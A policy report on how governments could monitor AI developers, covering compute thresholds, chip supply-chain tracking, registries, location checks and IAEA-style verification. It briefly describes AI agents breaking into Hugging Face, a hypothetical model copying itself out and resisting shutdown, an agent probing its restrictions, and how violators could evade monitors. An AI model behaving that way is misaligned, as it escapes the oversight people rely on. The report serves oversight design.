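# Monitoring AI developers and robot makers to catch dangerous systems early

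## What monitoring every AI developer means, and the case for it

In AI policy, monitoring means collecting information about what equipment AI developers own, what they do with it, and what the resulting systems can do. A developer is any company, state body or group that trains an advanced AI system or substantially modifies one. In most proposals the monitor is a government, a coalition of governments, or a body that acts for them.

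The most ambitious aim of such monitoring is to catch a dangerous system before it does serious harm. A dangerous system is an AI system, alone or directing machines such as robots, that could cause mass harm or act outside human control. Examples include a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and one that copied itself onto outside computers and kept working after its owners tried to stop it. A chatbot that gives bad tax advice does not qualify, even if it misleads many people.

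Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark set out an early version of the idea in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They wrote that governments lacked detailed and timely information about a technology that was advancing faster than ordinary rule-making, and should invest in measuring AI research, deployment and impacts. Some of their proposals were mild, such as analysing research publications to see how competitive a country was. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes much further, proposing mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and legal protection for whistleblowing employees. The worry is that a developer could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without any official knowing it existed. Governments would need the information before such a model exists, and before AI systems can automate AI research.

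In 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents (programs that pursue a task without step-by-step instruction) built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. By November the United States had opened a dialogue with China that includes a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Each government can use the channel to warn only of incidents it knows about.

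### From chip to released model

An AI system starts out as heavy equipment and ends up as a file. What a monitor can see changes accordingly.

Monitoring can start with the specialised chips that advanced AI runs on. Analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, each being the amount of hardware that performs like one Nvidia H100 chip. Very few firms can make these chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks: ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that goes beside them. A monitor could watch factory output, follow shipments and keep a register of who owns which chips and where they are.

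Developers install the chips in data centres. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts around the clock, on Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, and has to shed all that energy as heat. A monitor can therefore look for electricity records, cooling equipment and building permits. There are tens of thousands of data centres in the world, however, and Scher and Thiergart expect only a small fraction to hold AI chips (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). Ordinary regulation could help monitors find some of them. A bill before the US Congress would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental impacts to the Environmental Protection Agency every year (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026). The reports would not cover what the machines compute,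 but they would identify large sites.

Training is the computation that produces or improves a model. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "large-scale" to mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months. A monitor inside the building could meter the power, intercept the traffic between chips, read the activity logs, or rerun a sample of the declared work on trusted machines to check that the results match. It could then compare the total FLOP with any legal ceiling. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that four set a hard ceiling on training, with limits spanning a thousandfold range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

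Training produces the weights, a file of numbers that is the trained model. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. A file has no emissions or power use to observe, so the useful checks are who can access it, what prevents it from leaving the data centre, and whether the weights being tested are the same as those in use.

Testing shows what a model can do. A monitor might read the developer's summary of the results or question the model itself, and the two methods can lead to very different conclusions.

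Internal use comes next, and it is the hardest stage for outsiders to see. Staff can use a model to write code or run experiments for its successor before customers know the first model exists. Baker and colleagues note that checking public products would miss this entirely, as it would miss a private cyber-attack operation. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

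Once a model is released, anyone, including the monitor, can question it. Its answers show how it behaves but very little about how the developer made it. A dishonest developer might also recognise the tester. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download its weights, the monitor and everyone else can study the complete file.

### Four different jobs

Discussions of AI oversight often conflate monitoring, verification, evaluation and enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons, separates most of them, so its practice helps show how they differ.

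Monitoring means collecting information. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes a database in which the International Atomic Energy Agency gathers news reports, journal articles, trade announcements and social media posts about nuclear activity. The agency updates the database twice a day, but nothing in it amounts to a finding.

Verification means using the information collected to judge whether a declaration is true or a rule is kept. A nuclear facility submits an itemised list of its material, and the agency compares the list with what its inspectors measured on site to see if anything is missing. Krawec credits much of the system's success to cross-checking what the state declares against what inspectors find and what turns up elsewhere. She suggests an AI counterpart in which data-centre operators would confidentially list their chips,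 servers, memory and cooling systems, but rates it as hard to achieve soon because no existing body could demand the lists.

Verification checks a claim about an AI system, while evaluation examines the system itself, for example by measuring how much a model would help somebody trying to build a weapon of mass destruction. Good tests do not replace the other jobs because, as Baker and colleagues observe, a monitor with a perfect set of tests could still be unaware of a hidden model that needs testing.

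Enforcement comes after monitors find an apparent violation. The IAEA mostly leaves this to states. It reports what it finds to them, chiefly through the UN Security Council, and they decide on penalties.

### Watching companies, and states watching one another

A government can write the laws that developers on its own soil must obey. California's Senate Bill 53 follows a pattern in which developers design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) examines this pattern at length.

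Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations in November 2026 that would go much further. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, developers would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The trigger would be compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, which is close to the definition of a dangerous system given above. California has no such shutdown power today, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and the legislature would have to create it.

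Monitoring is harder between states than within one. Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggest reading their study as an answer to how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping a deal. In that case, the inspected party is a government that physically holds the chips and may spend billions of dollars on deceiving the inspector. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the same work, domestic companies tend to be less adversarial and less willing to break the law, so some of the tools would be overkill for them.

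States also have secrets to protect and would want to keep a rival's inspectors away from their model weights, so much of the technical work goes into methods that confirm compliance while revealing almost nothing else. A draft treaty from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also relies on older arms-control practices. Countries would gather their AI chips into declared sites, which the owner has reported to the monitor, where inspectors could confirm that the chips were present and check what they were doing. No party would interfere with the satellites and other intelligence tools that the others use to check on it.

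Domestic and international monitoring depend on each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA that the American and Chinese governments would each have to require their own companies to report serious incidents before the two could agree on when to notify each other. When a company breaks an international rule, the other party also has to work out whether the company's government was behind it.

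### The case in six premises

The argument for monitoring every developer is that governments could, with enough effort, detect a dangerous system in advance and could then stop it. It depends on all of the following premises.

1. A dangerous system shows a measurable sign. Something that a monitor can test, observe or count has to separate dangerous systems from the rest. Direct measures are scarce, so proposals often use the size of the training run as a stand-in, and Scher and Thiergart are open about its being a proxy.

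2. Building one needs scarce inputs that can be counted. The favoured input is compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. Baker and colleagues prefer it because electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up too little room.

3. Undeclared sites can be found. A register of data centres covers only what owners chose to put in it, and somebody has to look for the others.

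4. Inside declared sites, forbidden work can be told from permitted work. Most chips that can run a finished model (the industry calls this inference) can also train a new one. An operator may say that its chips are only serving customers, and the monitor needs some way to check.

5. The alarm comes early enough to act. Warning time is the interval between the moment somebody notices a danger and the moment nobody can stop it any more. The IAEA reaches its conclusions about each country roughly once a year. A large training run can start and finish in less.

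6. Somebody has the authority to look everywhere and to respond. "Everywhere" includes military laboratories and countries that never signed anything.

The same argument applies to robot makers, but monitors would need to count machines and their parts as well as chips, and inspect factories as well as data centres.

### Which premises fail alone, and which together

Baker and colleagues argue that a developer who wants to break a rule needs only one way around the monitor, and a sensible one picks the way with the lowest risk of discovery. Suppose that inspectors would catch 90% of violations at declared sites and 30% at undeclared ones. A careful violator would use an undeclared site, so the detection rate would be about 30%, and better inspections at declared sites would not raise it. This estimate is approximate, since a violator could split the work between both kinds of site or find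 the undeclared site too expensive.

The remaining premises operate in sequence, so their chances multiply. Let *s* be the chance that a dangerous system shows a sign the monitor can read, *h* and *d* the detection rates at hidden and declared sites once there is such a sign, *t* the chance that a detection comes in time, and *r* the chance that somebody then has the power to act and uses it. The chance of stopping the system is roughly

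*s* × min(*h*, *d*) × *t* × *r*

With 0.3 for the weaker detection rate and 0.8 for each of the other three terms, the result is about 0.15. These numbers are invented, but they show how multiplying fairly good values can give a poor result. Countable inputs have no separate term because they affect the result through the detection rates.

The measurable sign can fail to identify a dangerous system even when the rest of the monitoring works. A monitor might find every data centre and check every training run against a ceiling, and the dangerous system might still come from a run well under it. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from verification, because proving that a developer kept a rule does not prove that the rule targeted the right thing.

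Finding hidden sites and checking known ones can also fail separately. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a way to record the data going in and out of a declared cluster of chips, but it excludes undeclared clusters from its scope. Even if the method worked perfectly, it would not help find hidden sites.

Counting chips and finding hidden sites are closely linked. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that if monitors can follow every new chip from the factory to a declared site, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement begins. If chips leak out of the supply chain, monitors have to keep searching.

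If building a dangerous system took less compute, three premises would weaken at once. More groups could afford the inputs, which would make counting more expensive. Smaller sites look like ordinary buildings, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to break down before the other controls do. Forbidden work inside a large declared site could also become small enough to fall within the measurement error of the monitor's instruments.

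Authority includes both the right to inspect and the power to respond. Losing the right to inspect undermines other premises too, because inspectors on site can often stand in for monitoring technology that does not yet work, as Scher and Thiergart stress. Without inspectors, the checks on declared sites depend on that technology. The power to respond can be missing even when detection is perfect. Timing depends partly on the measurable sign, since a sign that appears only once a model is in use leaves less time than one that appears during training. Timing can also fail on its own if the sign was there early but the monitor read it late.

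## How to recognise a dangerous system

A monitor can judge whether a system is dangerous by the size of its training run, its measured capability or its observed behaviour. Size is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train the model. To measure capability, testers give the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and score the results. Behaviour is what the model does in use, including whether it stays within the limits its developer set. Behaviour is the most closely related to harm, but evidence of it usually comes last, while size is known earliest and is the least closely related.

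### The size of the training run

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives three reasons why lawmakers favour compute. Engineers have standard ways to measure it, the companies that run data centres may be able to check the figure, and a developer can estimate it before the model exists by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10,000 of them would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. Testers have no model to examine before training starts. A regulator who knows the plan can still demand a risk assessment at that stage, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests.

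The European Union and California both have compute thresholds in force. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption with evidence of what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

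California's SB 53 relies much more heavily on size. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. Legislators narrowed the bill to exclude models below the threshold, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A federal executive order once required reports at the same threshold, but *Beyond Training* (2026) lists it as revoked.

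Some international proposals would go further and ban the largest runs. The four hard ceilings that Koopmanschap and Barten compared come from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* (2025), Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) and MIRI's draft treaty.

| Proposal | Monitoring or licence above | Ban above |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) | 10^24 FLOP |
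| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | none listed | 10^25 FLOP |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 10^27 FLOP |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 10^27 FLOP |

The thresholds in the two laws have been slow to change. The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 but left the rules for the largest models on their original timetable, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. In April it had still not committed to doing so, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. In California, the Department of Technology must give the legislature its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business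 and Professions Code*. FPF's *California's SB 53* notes that only the legislature can adopt them.

Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reports that France and Germany wanted the EU's compute threshold raised to spare local firms. There is a case for raising it, because training compute for the most advanced language models grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate, a threshold set level with the largest run would be 1/125 of the largest run three years later, and would cover many models that nobody considers advanced. A threshold meant to single out the few leading developers therefore has to rise. But developers also keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute, so a threshold meant to catch a particular dangerous ability has to fall, and no single number can serve both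 purposes for long.

### How a threshold ages

If a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today and the compute needed falls by a factor *r* every year, it will take 10^26 / *r*^*t* after *t* years. The table shows the results for three years at several rates that researchers have proposed. The last column gives the time that 100 H100 chips would need at the same 40% of peak speed. For today's 10^26 FLOP, they would need 79 years.

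| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after three years | Time on 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.9 years |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 134 days |
| 10 times | 10^23 | 29 days |
| 20 times | 1.3 × 10^22 | 4 days |

If the compute needed to train a system with this ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, it will drop below MIRI's threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the strictest proposed ban, after about 4.2 years. If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, this will take about 2.6 years.

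The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The study covered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

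The 6 is more recent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) to put 179 models on one scale of ability. They then related ability to training compute:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *C* is ability and *F* is training FLOP. The slope *k* measures how much ability rises with extra compute, and *b* covers everything else, mainly better algorithms and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, a developer can match last year's ability with exp(Δ*b*/*k*) times less compute. The researchers estimated Δ*b* at 0.297 and *k* at 0.168, which gives a factor of about 6 a year. However, they estimated *k* from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Using one family alone gives a factor of 4, using another gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50.

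The most relevant rate for a monitor is how fast other developers catch up once one has shown that an ability is possible. Aaron Scher of MIRI estimated this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each score on a published index of model ability, he tracked how much the smallest training run that had reached it shrank between 2023 and 2025. The median reduction was a factor of 16 per year, and a weighted average was near 60. He expected a factor of 20 the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

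Rohin Shah, one of Ho's co-authors, criticised the method in the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He pointed out that its results for individual scores ranged from about 1 to more than 19,000 times a year, and that developers may have tuned later models to the benchmarks. But he also thought 3 times a year was too low for catch-up. His own forecast implied a fall of about 13 times in a year, which Scher also considered quite likely.

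Developers with small clusters may gain less than these rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the gains depend on scale. An earlier estimate put ten years of progress at a factor of 22,000, but for runs of around 10^16 FLOP the factor could be only 20. The evidence is thin, though, because the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP and the study projects the results up to 10^23. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this a heroic extrapolation.

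The average also hides large differences between companies. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that progress shared by all developers improved efficiency only 7.5 times over the period studied, while some developers needed up to 61 times more compute than others to reach the same ability. A run of 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP at a very efficient company could therefore match one of 10^26 FLOP at an inefficient company, even if both took place at the same time.

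Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, though it warns that all the underlying estimates are shaky. A factor of 10 is a reasonable planning figure for a cautious monitor. At that rate, a compute threshold that was right when it was set would be ten times too high a year later, so an annual review followed by a vote in the legislature would always be behind. *The Closing Window* predicts that governance based on compute would become infeasible if the trend continued until one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

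### What the FLOP count misses

After pre-training, developers put a model through further stages, together called post-training, in which it practises tasks and receives feedback. According to one estimate listed by Epoch AI, individual post-training techniques have usually improved models as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. The EU includes post-training compute in its cumulative total, but post-training that adds only a few per cent to that total can make a much larger difference to what the model can do. MIRI's draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

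A model can also do better if its user lets it think for longer, for instance by writing out its reasoning or by trying several approaches and keeping the best one. This happens at run time, during what is called inference, and adds nothing to the training total. The same weights could therefore be fairly harmless when run on one chip but a serious threat when run on a thousand. *Beyond Training* compared the existing threshold regimes and found that none of them attaches any obligation to inference.

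In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Developers usually count only the small model's training compute. Distillation weakens the case for monitoring less than these figures suggest, because a new ability appears first in the teacher's large training run, where a monitor has a chance of noticing it, before it spreads to small models that need little compute to train.

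Even an accurate FLOP count would have these gaps, and regulators can't yet be sure the counts are accurate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the jurisdictions it examined rely on developers' self-reported figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.

### Measured capability

Testing a model avoids most of these problems because the result doesn't depend on how the model gained its ability. Choosing what to test is difficult, though, because an overall score can hide the one skill that matters. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 on Epoch's general capabilities index in September 2026, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A model with a mediocre overall score could have a much larger lead in one dangerous field.

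Developers have defined danger levels for particular fields. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training make a known biological threat, and Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. In cybersecurity, High includes automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Critical includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help.

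Developers can place a model in one of these categories before anyone has proved that it belongs there. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help novices to make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology that July, also as a precaution. This is sensible, but it means that "reached the danger level" sometimes means only that testers could not rule the danger out. The evidence in cyber has since become more concrete. Singer and colleagues report that models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities.

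These levels are a weak guide for monitors because each developer defines them and decides whether its own model meets them. Outside testing, covered in a later section, can help. Tests also come late, since they need a model that is at least partly trained. The European Commission is discussing a remedy with the companies that have signed its code of practice. Developers would have to forecast when a future system might exceed the highest risk tier that any of their models has reached so far, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*. If accurate, such forecasts would give monitors who measure capability some of the advance notice that makes size an attractive measure.

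A monitor could also look for sudden jumps in ability across the industry. Ho and colleagues tried this on simulated data and could usually detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. When they simulated steady progress with no jump, the method still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average. That false alarm rate is tolerable if an alarm only prompts a closer look, but far too high to justify stopping anyone's work.

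### Observed behaviour

Behaviour is the most direct sign of danger, because if a model has broken into somebody's database, nobody needs to estimate whether it could. Behaviour can also show whether a model will use its skills against its developer's wishes, which capability scores don't measure. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were dangerous both because they were able to break in and because they did so.

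Dangerous behaviour is a late warning sign. It can appear only after the developer has built enough of the model for it to act and someone has connected it to tools and given it an opportunity, and then someone has to notice it. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by its results, including death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Monitors can't wait for an incident that large, so they have to rely on smaller ones, such as an agent looking for a way round its restrictions during an internal project.

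Small incidents are hard to interpret. An intrusion might come from a model acting on its own, from a criminal instructing it, or from an engineer who set up a test badly. Good behaviour is weak evidence that a model is safe. A model may have behaved well for six months because nobody gave it access to anything worth attacking.

According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), regulators can measure training compute reliably, but it may be a poor guide to risk. Data on how people use a released model could be a good guide but may be hard to collect. Some researchers defend compute thresholds if governments implement them well, some would drop them, and others would keep them only in combination with measures closer to the risk. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* takes the last position and advises against using compute alone.

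### A modest model that is good at intrusion

A hypothetical example shows how the signs apply to a single system. A security firm with forty employees downloads an open-weight model that another company trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The firm uses another 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train it on hacking exercises. The resulting model is average in most respects, but it can break into well-defended corporate networks with little supervision.

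The total is 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the thresholds in Europe and California. SB 53 would not treat the firm as a frontier developer. The European Commission could designate the model for its capabilities only if it learned about them. The EU AI Act also excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before bringing them to market. Of the four proposed bans, only MIRI's would apply, since the model exceeds both its general limit and its limit on post-training, though *A Narrow Path* would require a licence for modifications that increase a model's capability. A limit as low as MIRI's would also catch many harmless models, giving the monitor a high false-alarm rate.

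A general benchmark would show nothing unusual, because the extra training barely improved the model's mathematics or French. A test of hacking skill would reveal the problem, but nobody outside the firm has a reason to run one. Even after seeing a very high score, the monitor would still have to decide what to do, because the firm's honest customers pay it to find the same weaknesses that a criminal would exploit.

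The remaining sign of danger is how the system behaves. Suppose an employee misuses the model, or it strays beyond the network it was supposed to test. The victim sees an intruder and may take weeks to establish that a model was involved, let alone which one. If the firm had published the weights, the monitor could have run its own hacking test, but any would-be attacker could also have used the model. With private weights, the monitor would probably hear of the model only from the firm, a worried employee or the victim.

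## Counting the chips, the sites and the developers

The security firm in that example would have been easier to find through its hardware than through its model. Its extra training would have used 100 H100s for about two months, and it must have bought or rented them from someone. A government that knew where every AI chip was and who was using it would have a list of nearly everyone able to train an advanced model, including developers who had never reported anything.

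### Along the supply chain

The table shows the stages of the chip supply chain, from the machine that prints a chip's circuits to the building where the chip runs. The names of the firms at the chokepoints come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Stage | Who does it | What a monitor would record |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML, for the extreme-ultraviolet type | Serial number, buyer, location, service visits |
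| Chip fabrication | TSMC, for almost all advanced logic | Wafers processed, chip design, true customer |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Units shipped and their buyers |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC | Finished chips, each with a serial number |
| Servers | Many assemblers | Which chips went into which server, and who bought it |
| Installation | Data-centre operators | Address, owner, date of first use |

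Lithography machines are the easiest to count because they are huge and rare and need regular maintenance. The Match Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require toolmakers to get US permission to service restricted machines, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The toolmakers' applications would help show which factories still run the machines.

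The count at the chip factory is less exact. A factory prints many chips on one disc of silicon, called a wafer, and some of them are defective. A monitor who knows the number of wafers but not the defect rate can only estimate the number of good chips. Packaging is a better stage for counting because TSMC joins each processor to its memory there, making a finished object that can carry a serial number.

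Memory shipments provide a separate check on chip counts. If a chip design needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory and the three makers have shipped 80 million stacks, nobody can have built more than 10 million of those chips. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used the same reasoning to forecast chip output from projected memory shipments, because memory limits production. A chipmaker that under-reported its output would have to explain where the rest of its memory went.

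Koopmanschap and Barten expect this kind of tracking to work today. If it failed, governments could halt production altogether, because there are so few factories to close. They also think nobody could currently build a secret factory for the most advanced chips. However, they consider only technical feasibility, not legal and commercial resistance.

Chips can reach unintended buyers even when the supply chain is narrow. The Chinese technology company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC by ordering them through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. TSMC presumably knew how many chips it had made, but if the allegation is true, it was wrong about who would get them. A monitor at the factory would therefore have to investigate customers as well as count chips.

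Chips are harder to trace after packaging. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that vendors often deliver them to a server assembler, who sells to another buyer, and that the finished servers can take weeks or months to begin operating in a data centre.

### Registers and location checks

A chip registry would work much like a vehicle registry. Each entry would list a chip's serial number, model, owner and location, and the owner would have to report any sale, move or disposal. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a chip registry.

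The proposals disagree about how many chips someone can own before the system covers them. MIRI's draft treaty starts monitoring at 16 H100s. *A Narrow Path* sets its licensing limit at 10^17 operations a second, or roughly 100 H100s running at peak speed, and *Keep the Future Human* sets its limit at 10^18, or roughly 1,000.

A registry goes out of date as soon as somebody moves a chip without reporting it. To check a chip's location, monitors could send inspectors, ask the owner to attest to it, or have a trusted server send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The chip also needs a secret key to prove that the reply came from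 the right chip.

*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated checks based on reply time with H100s. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software combines reply times with data from the server to judge whether chips are where they should be (*Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, EconoTimes, 2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software (*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin, 2026).

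The software covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery but has not said what happens to customers who fail them (TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). Even if each chip were as powerful as two H100s, the software would cover only about 1% of the computing power that chip designers had sold by the end of 2025.

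In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip tracking in a proposed US law "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the law, said that Nvidia's own staff had told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, but Nvidia's later decision to require tracking makes his account more believable. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a different objection, that a location feature gives attackers another way into the chip. That risk is a reason to test the feature thoroughly, and perhaps to prefer inspections at sensitive sites.

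### Customs, banks and cloud customers

Governments already collect records that could expose gaps in a registry. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest looking for countries that import far more AI chips than their declared data centres need. They also suggest that banks flag unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they already do for suspected money laundering. In the early 2010s, a bank's report of suspected laundering helped uncover an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. Both methods are weaker against a country that makes its own chips or a buyer who uses shell companies to conceal purchases.

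Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute depend heavily on what the records include. Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch's data, in which Chinese owners held 1.12 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or 5.5%. That figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs and production records since 2022 to estimate China's share at about 10%, against 72% for the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and estimates about 2.8 million (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million), or an eighth to a seventh of the total. Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat their own figures for Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound.

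Even a complete registry of chip owners could miss two of the leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, because they own very little of the compute they use. They rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google, and Epoch's ownership data lists the chips under those companies.

Cloud companies would therefore have to check their customers, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. They would record who the customer is, who ultimately controls it and how much compute it uses. Of the eight international proposals, only *A Narrow Path* and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* include this. A developer who rents from five cloud companies could look small to each of them, so somebody would have to add up their records.

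The United States has made a start through export controls. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for certain chip shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. Operators may also need a licence to start serving such a company with chips they already have (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). To comply, operators must find out where their large customers are based, but the rule doesn't require them to report what an American or European customer is training.

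### How many chips, and where

The 20.2 million figure is Epoch's estimate of everything the leading chip designers had sold by the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten call these "frontier chips", but the figure matches Epoch's total in H100-equivalents, which differs from the number of physical chips. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPU chips that Google uses, which Epoch counts as 2 million H100-equivalents.

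Epoch's conversion compares chips only by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. By that measure, the world's total AI compute grew 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026, but its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. A registry should therefore list physical chips by model, so that officials can recalculate the total when a different kind of work becomes important.

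Epoch AI could assign 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to a particular company. It calculates that five firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. A monitor could therefore cover most of the world's AI compute by getting accurate lists from these five American companies.

Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in China and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of them, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. A million H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days if they were all in one place, but nobody has evidence that they are.

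A monitor can know who owns the chips without knowing where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had matched only about 15% of the stock to identified large sites. By late November 2026, Epoch's data had grown to cover 96 AI data centres with enough power for 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment (Epoch AI). The largest by compute, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s.

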